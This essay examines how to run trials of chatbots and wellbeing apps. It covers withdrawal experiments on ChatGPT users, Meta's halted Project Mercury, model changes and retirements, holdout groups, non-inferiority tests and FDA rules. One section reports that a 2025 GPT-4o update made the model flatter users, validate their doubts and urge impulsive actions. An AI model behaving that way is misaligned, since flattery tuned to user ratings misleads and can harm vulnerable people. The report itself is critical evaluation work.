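Three months into the Mindsurf trial, the economists took premium access away from a random half of the app group, and those women did no worse than the women who kept it. This was a small withdrawal experiment, in which researchers randomly choose some existing users of a product and take it away from them. The design is especially useful for ChatGPT because hundreds of millions of people use it every week. In 2026, a team from Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group.

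### The waitlist in reverse

Unlike someone who has talked to a chatbot every evening for two years, a person who receives one from researchers didn't seek it out, may still be enjoying the novelty and hasn't built habits around it. If a chatbot gradually replaces phone calls to friends, a four-week trial such as OpenAI and MIT's will end before the friendships lapse. Comparing long-term users with non-users doesn't solve the problem, because lonely people may be more likely to take up a chatbot. Non-users are also becoming scarce, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*.

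In a waitlist trial, the control group goes without the product. In a withdrawal experiment, the treatment group does. Let N be the net effect of using the product, its benefits minus its harms. E and P are again the effects of expectation and of the wish to please the researchers, W is the effect of being told to wait, and T is the temporary discomfort of losing a habit. If the parts simply add up, the two designs measure different totals:

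- Waitlist trial: product group's improvement minus waitlist's = N + E + P + W
- Withdrawal experiment: abstaining group's improvement minus continuing users' = −N + E + P − T

Expectation makes the product look better in a waitlist trial, because people hope the new app will help, and worse in a withdrawal experiment, because people hope the break will help. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, expectation and the wish to please add 1 point, and W and T are zero. The waitlist trial will show a benefit of 1 point and the withdrawal experiment a harm of 1 point. Flourish and Mindsurf both reduced loneliness compared with a waitlist, and giving up ChatGPT reduced it too. All three results can be true, since the products differ, but expectation alone could produce the same pattern.

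Drug companies run similar trials, randomly switching some patients who have done well on a drug to an identical-looking placebo. Patients in these trials don't know whether they are still getting the drug, but people can tell when they have lost access to a chatbot.

A withdrawal experiment also can't reverse all the effects of past use. If three years of using a chatbot led someone to lose two close friends, two weeks without it won't bring them back. The experiment measures the effect of continued use on people with that history, which may be much smaller than the effect of having started.

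### Fourteen days or one

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users through Prolific. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly with Chrome and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of the 1,250 who qualified, 625 took part. The team randomly assigned 306 to abstain from AI for 14 days and 319 for one day.

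A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI websites. It also checked each participant's ChatGPT account for new conversations, which allowed it to detect ChatGPT use on a phone. It did not check accounts with other assistants, so the team relied on participants to report that use themselves. Participants who complied for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, which gave them a reason not to report it. Among those who completed the final survey of the two-week period, 81% of the abstaining group and 92% of the control group complied fully.

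The one-day control is meant to make the groups more alike. Everyone agreed to a break from AI, installed the extension and went without AI for at least a day. The team hoped this would make participants less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and would keep the control group from dropping out. One day without AI probably has little lasting effect, so the design keeps most of the contrast between the groups. But it doesn't equalise expectations, because the control group knew from the second day that its break was over.

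Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of control in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. People who deactivated Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 US election reported an emotional state 0.06 standard deviations better than people who deactivated it for only the first of those weeks.

### More company, but no better mood

| Outcome | Abstaining group compared with control (standard deviations) | p | p after correction |
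|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 | not corrected |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| In-person interaction | +0.18 | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Loneliness, two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.016 | 0.047 |

An effect of 0.10 is half the size researchers conventionally call small. It means the average person in the abstaining group was less lonely than about 54% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Emotional state, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly.

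The abstract also lists time spent socialising among the significant increases. In the daily surveys, the average difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.077), but the gap widened significantly over the two weeks.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges with other people. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe may ring a parent instead. In the final survey, 7.7% of the abstaining group's comments described turning to people for help or interaction that AI would otherwise have provided. About 42% of comments described better social interactions, a similar share described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed ones. An exploratory analysis linked socialising after one week with lower loneliness after two, but the study didn't assign participants to socialise, so something else, such as having a good week, could explain both.

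People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from the break (p = 0.021), while daily time on the chatbot made no difference. This fits the idea that trials with new users miss effects that build up slowly. But the team didn't randomly assign how long people had used ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

### How far to trust the loneliness result

The team preregistered separate predictions about loneliness and emotional state, and judged each by its own uncorrected p-value. It applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the other wellbeing measures and to the social outcomes. This division is defensible because the team made it in advance and reported that one of its two predictions had failed. But correcting for just those two predictions would lower the significance threshold for the smaller p-value to 0.025, and the loneliness result would narrowly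 miss it. The follow-up result for loneliness did pass a correction.

The team also departed from its preregistered analysis, which compared the groups at the end of the break after adjusting for their starting scores. The main analysis uses every survey, which makes it more precise. Zhao and colleagues disclose the change and report that a weighted version of the planned analysis gave effects of similar size and direction. But the main p-value is 0.028, so an effect of similar size could have a p-value on either side of 0.05. The data and code are public, so others can check the results.

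Dropout is a bigger worry. At the end of the two weeks, 86% of the abstaining group and 74% of the control group answered the survey; at follow-up, 76% and 66% did. The control group had much less reason to stay, since its bonus was $5.71. If the abstaining group's extra respondents, about 14% of those who answered, were the people whose loneliness had improved most, leaving them out would shrink the follow-up difference by roughly 0.18 standard deviations, slightly more than the whole effect. This worst case is unlikely, but the claim that the benefit lasted depends on the truth not being close to it.

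It is harder to tell whether participants' expectations affected the results. Mood and general wellbeing didn't improve, as they should have if people had simply reported that a break from technology was good for them. But participants reported their own loneliness and social contact, and they knew which group they were in. At follow-up, the abstaining group also reported using AI much less than the control group did. Usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference, but the records are too imprecise to show that the reports were wrong.

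A future trial could test whether expectations affect the results by asking participants, before assigning them to groups, whether they think AI is good or bad for them. If only those who think it is bad feel better without it, expectation is the more likely explanation.

### What the result means for companion users

About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. A fifth had never used it socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial suggests that a chatbot can affect people's social lives even if they use it for recipes and emails, so trials of any chatbot should measure contact with other people. It doesn't show whether someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night would be better off without it.

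The effect on companion users could be larger if the chatbot takes up evenings they would otherwise spend with friends, or in the opposite direction if it is their main source of comfort. The $40 requirement makes the trial even less informative about them because it excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for that amount, which probably includes the most attached companion users.

Evidence about these users is still observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), by a team that overlaps with Zhao's, links sustained chatbot companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. The team surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had chosen to stop using chatbots, perhaps because they had met a partner or made new friends, which could improve their wellbeing regardless of the chatbot's effect. The team applied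 a statistical correction for the 63% who didn't return, but no such correction can substitute for randomly assigning people to stop.

A withdrawal experiment could answer the question, but its participants would need more protection than office workers in a trial. People in the Kirk trial became sadder about their conversations ending when they were about to lose access, after only a month of using the chatbot. Researchers would have to offer help in a crisis and let anyone resume at any time. They would also have to keep those who resumed in the analysis, because the people who found the break hardest would be the most likely to return. A gentler version would remove the companion persona but keep the assistant. This would also separate the effects of companionship from those of practical help, which Zhao and colleagues couldn't do because they blocked everything.

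### Project Mercury

A company can run withdrawal experiments on its own users without telling anyone the results. Meta began one in 2019, code-named Project Mercury, according to *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court brief that quotes internal documents about the study. The brief comes from US school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. Meta planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using them. It hired the research firm Nielsen and intended to combine surveys with usage records.

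In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the brief, Meta then halted the project and never published the results. Internally, the company attributed participants' answers to the "existing media narrative" about it. One employee worried that staying silent would make Meta look like tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cigarettes.

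Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its methodology was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). He also accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotes. In Firstpost's *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down* (2025), he argues that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, and that this does not show Facebook's actual effect.

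Stone's objection is reasonable, and it also applies to Zhao's trial. It is a reason to distrust the pilot's result, but not to keep it private. The brief doesn't give the pilot's number of participants or the size of its effects, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was. The plaintiffs also chose which documents to quote. A judge later refused to dismiss one district's claims before trial, according to the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, but that doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

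Registration is meant to prevent this kind of dispute. If Meta had entered the month-long study in a public registry before it began, outsiders would have known which outcomes Meta planned to measure and could have asked why no results appeared. If the method was flawed, an explanation dated 2020 would be more convincing than one a spokesman gave five years later in response to a lawsuit. Registration would not have forced Meta to publish the results, because the federal duty to post them covers only products the FDA regulates.

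The Facebook experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which academics ran with Meta's cooperation, was published, but such partnerships have limits. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes another experiment with Meta, in which the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text. But all the measurements ran through Meta's own systems, and the project's independent evaluator had called the arrangement "independence by permission".

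### Experiments on chatbot users

Companies have a reason to keep such research private. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury the company shouldn't release its user research, because a famous leak had shown him how others could misrepresent it. But courts can order disclosure. Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* reports that the highest court in Washington, D.C., left in place orders that Meta hand over communications about its research on young users' wellbeing. A company may therefore decide it is safest not to study harm at all. A registration rule that applied only to companies that chose to run such studies would give them another reason not to.

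Some chatbot companies register trials with recruited volunteers. Woebot Health and Flourish Science have used ClinicalTrials.gov, and OpenAI and MIT preregistered their joint trial on AsPredicted. Those records don't show whether any chatbot company registers the experiments it runs on its ordinary users. Registration would be voluntary, so outsiders can't tell from a missing entry whether an experiment took place.

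Zhao's trial is an example of how a company can support this research without controlling it. An OpenAI grant helped pay the participants, but the team chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the money. Zhao and colleagues say OpenAI had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish.

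## GPT-4o and the trial result that outlives its product

When students tested Flourish in the autumn of 2024, the app sent their messages to OpenAI, where GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini wrote Sunnie's replies. Cachia and colleagues describe several dozen prompts, or written instructions for the model, and a review team whose feedback the company uses to keep improving the system. They don't name a dated version of either model or say, in describing their methods, whether anyone revised the prompts during the six weeks.

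The missing date could matter because developers who use OpenAI's models can either name a dated version, which stays the same, or write "gpt-4o" and get the current default. According to *Reminder* (2024), a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, the default was due to switch to the August 2024 version on 2 October 2024. Students at the University of Washington had started the trial on 26 September, and Chapman's started on the day of the switch. If Flourish used the undated name, its underlying model would have changed in the first week of the trial without any action by the company.

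If a drug company replaced the active ingredient of an approved pill, it would have a new drug and need new trials. An app can lose the AI model it runs on when a supplier withdraws it, yet keep its name, icon and published results.

### What happened to GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and changed it repeatedly in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2024 update that users tended to prefer, although the company admitted it couldn't say exactly how the replies differed. A January 2025 update made the model use more emoji.

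In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, OpenAI had run an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, and the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

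In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, wrote that this could be "a sudden and unpleasant loss" for someone who relied on GPT-4o for life advice. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

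On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, that would be 100,000 people. The company acknowledged that some of them had preferred the model's warmth. Users could continue their old conversations, but newer models wrote the replies (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

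App makers kept access for longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the May 2024 version. The remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini will stop working on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna in their place. It announced the January shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". Some customers may be able to keep a retired model running by paying for dedicated capacity. Otherwise, about two years after the trial ended, OpenAI will no longer offer the models that Flourish's students talked to.

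| Model version | Version date | Shutdown date | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (second version) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | April 2027 | 12 months |

The table shows how little time a trial may have. The Flourish team posted its paper about 14 months after the first students enrolled. A team that worked at the same speed with GPT-5.4 nano, starting on its release day, would publish after OpenAI had retired the model. The table doesn't prove that model lifetimes are getting shorter, because a recent model can appear on a list of retirements only if OpenAI is retiring it early.

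### Four things that change

| What changes | Who decides | Can a trial freeze it? |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model | The supplier | Yes, by naming a dated version, until the supplier retires it |
| Prompts and features | The app maker | Yes, but faults stay in place too |
| What the app remembers about each user | The app and the user together | Only by switching memory off or resetting it, which changes the product |
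| What people use the app for | The users | No, but researchers can record it |

An app maker can avoid depending on its supplier's timetable by using a model that anyone may download and keep, such as the version of Llama that Kirk and colleagues steered in their friendliness trial. The company then has to run the model itself and may fall behind competitors that use newer models.

A dated model version also has to stay unchanged. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of one ChatGPT model and unintentionally shortened a second setting as well. It corrected the second change on 4 February, more than three weeks later (OpenAI). Researchers whose participants used ChatGPT in those weeks could not have recorded that change, because OpenAI hadn't noticed it.

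Memory is harder to handle because it makes the product different for every participant. Flourish has a long-term memory and adjusts Sunnie's conversational style to each user's feedback, so by week 6 two students with the same model and prompts could have been talking to different coaches. The trial can still estimate the average effect of being given the app, but a student who joins later, with a new model and an empty memory, doesn't get what participants had at the end. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made flattery worse, so a short test with new accounts could miss a problem that appears only after months of use.

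People also change what they use a chatbot for. After the April episode, OpenAI wrote that it was seeing people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had a year earlier. If a trial's participants mostly wanted help with essays, its results may be of little use for predicting how the same software affects people who ask it for advice about their marriages.

Some trial results are more likely than others to hold after a change of model. In the Kirk trial, warm and cold versions of the same model had nearly identical effects on emotional health over a month, but very different effects on attachment. ChatMind and ChatGPT reduced depression by similar amounts, though with a wide margin of error. If much of an app's benefit comes from its exercises, or from having somewhere to talk, a modest average gain may well persist when the model changes. Findings about attachment and safety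 probably won't. Woebot Health's check of its generated replies, for example, covered one model behind one set of filters, so a new model needs a new check.

### Tested apps and available apps

Sometimes the whole app disappears. *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* identified 81 self-guided apps in controlled trials published since 2006 and checked whether people could still get them. The team, led by researchers at Orygen, an Australian centre for youth mental health, found that 42 (52%) were still available and 18 were not. It couldn't determine the status of the other 21.

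Orygen's *New research reveals disconnect between the science of mental health apps* (2026) reported that only half of rigorously tested apps are publicly available. This is a little too pessimistic, because the availability of 21 apps is unknown. Among the 60 apps with a clear answer, 70% were available. The researchers searched from English-speaking countries, and only half of the authors they contacted replied, so some of the apps they didn't find may be available in the countries where they were tested. However, nine of the 42 available apps require an access code that ordinary customers may be unable to get.

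Apps that did better in trials were no more likely to stay available. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations for available apps and 0.45 for the rest, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.228). In trials with an active control, the available apps had an effect of 0.01 and the others 0.38 (p = 0.016). That difference is larger, but it comes from one of several extra analyses and would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for them.

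An app can also count as available when it has changed so much that its trial participants would not recognise it. The review lists Actissist, an app for people with psychosis, as available because another app, CareLoop, now contains its material. The trials were four years old on average. If a chatbot had been tested that long ago, its app store listing would give almost no indication of which model now writes its replies.

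### Freezing the product and keeping a log

The simplest answer is to keep the product fixed during the trial and report exactly what it was. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard reporting guidelines for randomised trials, researchers should state which version of an algorithm they tested. The CHART statement, a 2025 guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice, includes a similar recommendation for language models.

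Besides the app's version number, a useful log for a chatbot trial would give the model's dated name, the full prompts, the memory settings and any safety filters, with the date of every change and the number of participants who had each version. The team could also send the chatbot the same hundred test messages every day and save the replies. If the replies suddenly became longer or more flattering, the researchers would know something had changed, even if the supplier had announced nothing. Before enrolling anyone, they should check that the supplier has no plans to retire the model before the last follow-up. OpenAI now lists shutdown dates in a form that software can read.

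Keeping a log takes little work, and a company that doesn't want competitors to read its prompts could deposit them with a journal or an outside researcher. Freezing the app has greater drawbacks. Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trials of Intervention Principles* that a locked app keeps its defects, including those that appear only when hundreds of people start to use it. Participants may also miss improvements. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to recognise signs of distress more accurately (OpenAI). A team that had frozen the earlier version would have had to decide whether to keep vulnerable people on a model it knew was worse in a crisis.

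Freezing a version makes clear what the researchers tested, but the company will probably have replaced that version by the time anyone reads the result, so freezing doesn't help the next customer either.

### Testing a principle

Mohr and colleagues propose letting the software change while keeping the idea behind it fixed. Before the trial, the researchers write a "principle statement" that names the strategies the app uses, any technical features that matter to the question, and the outcome the app should improve. They may then change anything the statement doesn't mention. For Flourish, the statement might be that the app uses conversation with an AI coach to help students notice their emotions, practise short wellbeing exercises and contact other people, with the aim of improving positive mood.

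The paper's example is MyFitnessPal, a diet app that helps people set goals and record what they eat. Barcode scanning makes recording easier without changing the principle behind the app. Social networking adds two new strategies, advice from other people and a sense of accountability to them, so a better result might come from these rather than the original principle.

Mohr and colleagues advise researchers to consider each change together with all the earlier ones, since a series of harmless changes can add up to a different product. They warn that an apparent improvement can backfire. Reminders may bring people back at first but reduce the number who stay. A leaderboard may motivate some users and discourage others, which makes scores more variable and a real effect harder to detect. The people who decide on changes should not see the control group's results, or they may adjust the app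 until it outperforms the control. *IDEAS (Integrate, Design, Assess, and Share)*, a later guide to developing digital health tools, also accepts refinement during a trial but warns that drastic changes weaken the result.

The proposal suits an app whose makers write every line. A language model is harder to divide into principles and details, because replacing it changes every reply at once. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o left ChatGPT's features in place but added a habit of agreeing with people, which no developer would have put in a principle statement. Mohr and colleagues also wrote that changes during a trial are usually minor and infrequent. But between 22 January and 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced at least five changes to the tone or style of ChatGPT's standard models, about one a month.

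Companies could also exploit a broad principle. Cachia and colleagues conclude that generative AI can deliver population-level wellbeing programmes if people design it purposefully and ethically. That principle would cover Flourish on any future model, as well as many of its competitors, but their trial compared one app with a waitlist. Mohr and colleagues say the strongest test of a principle is to withhold it from some participants, for example by giving them the same chatbot without the exercises. If the benefit still appeared after a change of model, the claim about the principle would be much stronger.

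### Trials that add and drop versions

In a platform trial, several treatments share one control group and one set of rules, and researchers can drop a treatment or add another while the trial continues. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested a series of Covid-19 treatments this way. A platform trial of a chatbot could start with the current version, add the next model when it comes out, and drop the old one when the supplier retires it.

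Sharing a control group reduces the number of participants needed. Testing three versions in separate trials takes six groups, because each version needs its own control group, while a platform trial takes four. If each group needs 393 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.2, the total falls from 2,358 to 1,572. The reduction is smaller if the versions arrive one after another, because each must be compared with people who enrolled during the same period. Students who join in September differ from those who join just before exams, and free chatbots improve in the meantime. The trial therefore has to keep recruiting people to the control group for as long as it runs, and this needs funding.

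Some platforms also change the odds of assignment during a trial, so that more newcomers get the version that is doing best. Mohr and colleagues suggest this for apps and say early usage could help show which version is ahead. Relying on early usage would be risky for a companion chatbot. Users apparently liked the flattering GPT-4o, so a trial that favored the version with more usage or approval could have assigned more and more participants to it. The odds should depend on the outcome the trial is supposed to improve, even if that takes weeks longer to measure.

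When developers only need to choose between two designs, Mohr and colleagues would accept a p-value below 0.50, which reduces the number of people needed by about 70%. That threshold is reasonable for choosing the colour of a button, because picking either of two equally good options does no harm, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that a new model is safe.

### Holdout groups and the sizes they need

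A holdout group is a random set of users whom the company keeps on an older version, or without a feature, while everyone else gets the update. Ordinary A/B tests compare one change at a time for a few days or weeks, whereas a year-long holdout can measure the combined effect of a series of changes.

A trial comparing two versions needs about 15.7/d² people per group, the same formula as for a waitlist trial. Differences between versions are small, so the required sample is much larger.

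| Difference to detect | Example of such a comparison | People per group | To enrol per group, if 70% finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | A typical available app against its control | 144 | about 210 |
| 0.10 | A noticeably better model against the old one | 1,570 | about 2,240 |
| 0.05 | A small change of tone or prompts | 6,280 | about 8,970 |

The examples for the last two rows are guesses, but the effects of two versions of a chatbot will usually differ less than the effects of a chatbot and no chatbot. Adjusting for each person's starting score reduces the numbers by about half if starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7.

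Small changes also accumulate. Suppose that five releases in a row each make users 0.02 standard deviations lonelier. A separate test of each release would need 39,250 people per group to detect the harm. A holdout group that skipped all five would differ from other users by 0.10 standard deviations, and 1,570 people per group would be enough to detect that.

A university can run the trial in the first row of the table. The trial in the last row requires more than 12,000 people to finish, about 26 times as many as enrolled in the Flourish trial, and the next release would require another trial of the same size. For a company with a million users, that is just over 1% of its customers, and it can assign them to groups in software. Getting them to answer surveys is harder. If only one user in ten answers, the company must ask about 63,000 people per group, and those who answer may be unusually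 content or unusually angry. The company will be tempted to use clicks and ratings instead, which it already has for everyone, but those measures made the April 2025 update look good.

The method that best fits a changing product therefore relies most on the company that sells it. The company chooses the outcomes, assigns the users and holds the data. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the results if the company registered one protocol for all its releases, with the same primary outcome each time, and let an outside team run the surveys. The economists who evaluated Mindsurf had that kind of independence for one trial, but an outside team could repeat such a trial every month only if the company kept cooperating.

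App makers also depend on their suppliers. A holdout group kept on GPT-4o would end when the model is retired in January 2027, unless the company paid for dedicated capacity. A company that wants a holdout to last must withhold a feature it controls, such as memory or daily reminders.

### Showing that a new version is no worse

Companies release many models without claiming that they improve wellbeing. A company may want a cheaper or faster model, or its supplier may have withdrawn the old one, and it needs to know whether users will lose anything in the change. As with ChatMind and ChatGPT, finding no significant difference between the old and new models would not settle this.

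A non-inferiority trial is designed for this purpose. The researchers first set a margin, the largest loss they would accept. The new version passes only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes a loss that large or larger. If the two versions are equally good, the formula above gives the number of people needed per group, with the margin in place of d. For an app that is 0.33 better than nothing, a margin of 0.10 would allow the new version to lose almost a third of that benefit and would require 1,570 people per group.

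Small losses can also add up over repeated tests. With 1,570 people per group, a version that is 0.03 worse than the last one has about an even chance of passing. Ten such releases in a row would remove 0.30 of the original 0.33, even though each passed its own test. Drug researchers call this biocreep. A company can guard against it by comparing every new version with the original, or with people who have no access to the product. Once the supplier has retired the original model, only the second comparison is possible, so the company has to run something like its first trial again every few years.

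The test is also slow compared with the pace of releases. The Flourish trial lasted six weeks, which is longer than the typical gap between the tone changes that OpenAI announced in early 2026. Companies could run the full test only when they change the model, and use automated checks and small surveys for other updates. But it is hard to know in advance which changes are small. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle", and concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch (OpenAI).

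### Consent and the people held back

Releasing a new model to everyone at once exposes more people to an untested change than a trial does, and it leaves no comparison group to show what the change did. Users often dislike being experimented on by a company, and a holdout group can look like a decision to give some people a worse product. But that is true only if the company knows which version is better. In April 2025, people held back from the GPT-4o update would have had the better version.

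This argument justifies random assignment but doesn't remove the need for the opt-in consent that Phang and colleagues recommend. After the April episode, OpenAI planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers would test a model and comment on it before launch. Such volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and without random assignment their comments can't show how the model affects loneliness or mood. The company could instead ask for consent once, at sign-up, and then randomly assign those who agree whenever a new version is ready.

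Some updates should never have a holdout group. If a company knows that a new filter handles messages about suicide better, everyone should get it at once, including the people held back from other changes. A holdout also needs an end date and an independent board that can end it early. Mohr and colleagues suggest that a trial's monitoring board could also help decide on software changes, if it can act quickly enough.

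People attached to the old version have the opposite complaint, since for them moving to the new model means losing something. A company that intends to retire a model anyway could study the effects of that loss by moving consenting users over in random order during two or three months. Nobody would lose access sooner than planned, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison for those who had moved. OpenAI instead staggered the end of GPT-4o by type of customer. Business and education accounts kept it inside their custom chatbots until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after everyone else had lost it (OpenAI). Offices and universities differ from people at home in too many ways for that comparison to show how losing the model affected anyone.

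## The FDA's 2025 panel and the rules that would compel a trial

A chatbot company can ignore all of these designs, because no US law requires the maker of a wellbeing app to run a trial. Drug companies run trials because, since 1962, they have had to show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a new drug works and get the FDA's approval before selling it.

That condition makes the other safeguards enforceable. An FDA reviewer who finds a control group too weak can reject the application, and a company that hides a bad trial risks losing the whole US market. Fines for failing to post results are a much weaker deterrent, since the FDA has never imposed one.

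The FDA also regulates some software as medical devices, under looser rules. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires independent proof of safety and effectiveness. A company can often get 510(k) clearance for a low- or moderate-risk device by showing that it is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The agency still expects well-controlled trials of software that treats psychiatric disorders, though most wellbeing apps don't have to meet that expectation. Otsuka, for example, tested Rejoyn against a sham before the agency cleared it.

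### How a wellbeing app stays outside the rules

Under US law, software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the agency infers that intention from what the company says about the product and how it designs and distributes it. An app can escape regulation on any of three grounds.

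| Ground | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No medical purpose | Software that doesn't meet the definition of a device | A chatbot that its maker sells purely as a friend |
| Healthy-lifestyle exclusion, in law since December 2016 | Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with a disease | An app that plays music to help people relax |
| Enforcement discretion | Low-risk software that may be a device, but for which the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules | A "skill of the day" for psychiatric patients whose anxiety rises |

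The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, replaced a 2019 version. Under it, the agency leaves a product alone if the company makes only wellness claims and the product is low risk. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* concludes that the new version adds some flexibility without rewriting the policy, though some commentators saw it as deregulation.

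A product fails the risk test if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls. These criteria suit physical devices better than chatbots. A chatbot can encourage a delusion, and the guidance doesn't settle whether that makes it dangerous. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker on an app maker's website, points out that the guidance never mentions AI. The FDA also warns that a product's inclusion under the policy is not evidence that it is safe or effective.

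### One app in four wordings

Whether an app is legally a medical device depends on its intended use, so a company can change its app's status by rewording one sentence in its claims. The table applies the FDA's examples to claims that an app like Flourish might make.

| Claim | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Helps you manage stress | Wellness product | The FDA lists stress management as a wellness claim |
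| Encourages sleep habits that, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety" | Wellness product | Very close to one of the FDA's own examples |
| Reduces symptoms of depression and anxiety | Probably a device | Promises to improve a condition directly, without the healthy-lifestyle wording |
| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | Device | The FDA gives this as an example of a claim that goes too far |

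The claims on Flourish Science's App Store page, about positive emotions, resilience and stress, are close to the first row. Its May 2026 press release, with its "reductions in depression and anxiety symptoms", is closer to the third. The FDA expects marketing material to stay within the wellness claim, so it could take a press release into account. The company could reply that it was reporting a research finding, and that people without a disorder also have such symptoms. The app's code would be the same in all four rows, but only the claims in the last two would normally require the company to go to the FDA before selling it.

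Companies that make companion chatbots can avoid the question more easily because loneliness is not a disease. A company that promises only companionship makes no medical claim, even if some of its users are severely depressed.

Companies do have a reason to seek FDA clearance voluntarily. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the FDA's advisers in 2025 that insurers tend to cover prescription software the FDA has cleared, and don't yet cover chatbots that work on their own. A company must weigh the insurance payments against the cost of a trial its product might fail.

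### The meeting of 6 November 2025

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose recommendations don't bind the agency, met online to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The chair, Ami Bhatt, excluded general-purpose chatbots at the start, so the panel considered products whose makers claim they diagnose or treat a disorder. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices but no generative AI for a mental health condition, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

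People in mental health trials improve a great deal on placebo, so the FDA said in its briefing paper that the sham or active control should match the product in everything except the ingredient that is supposed to work. The control should take up as much of participants' time, be as easy to use, and have the same sounds, images and game features. Staff should get comparable training for both versions, and someone independent should check the blinding before the main trial starts.

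The FDA cleared Rejoyn even though the sham in its trial left out the lessons and the trial narrowly missed its primary outcome. A legal duty to run a trial therefore doesn't guarantee a demanding one. The agency also doesn't explain how to build a sham for a chatbot.

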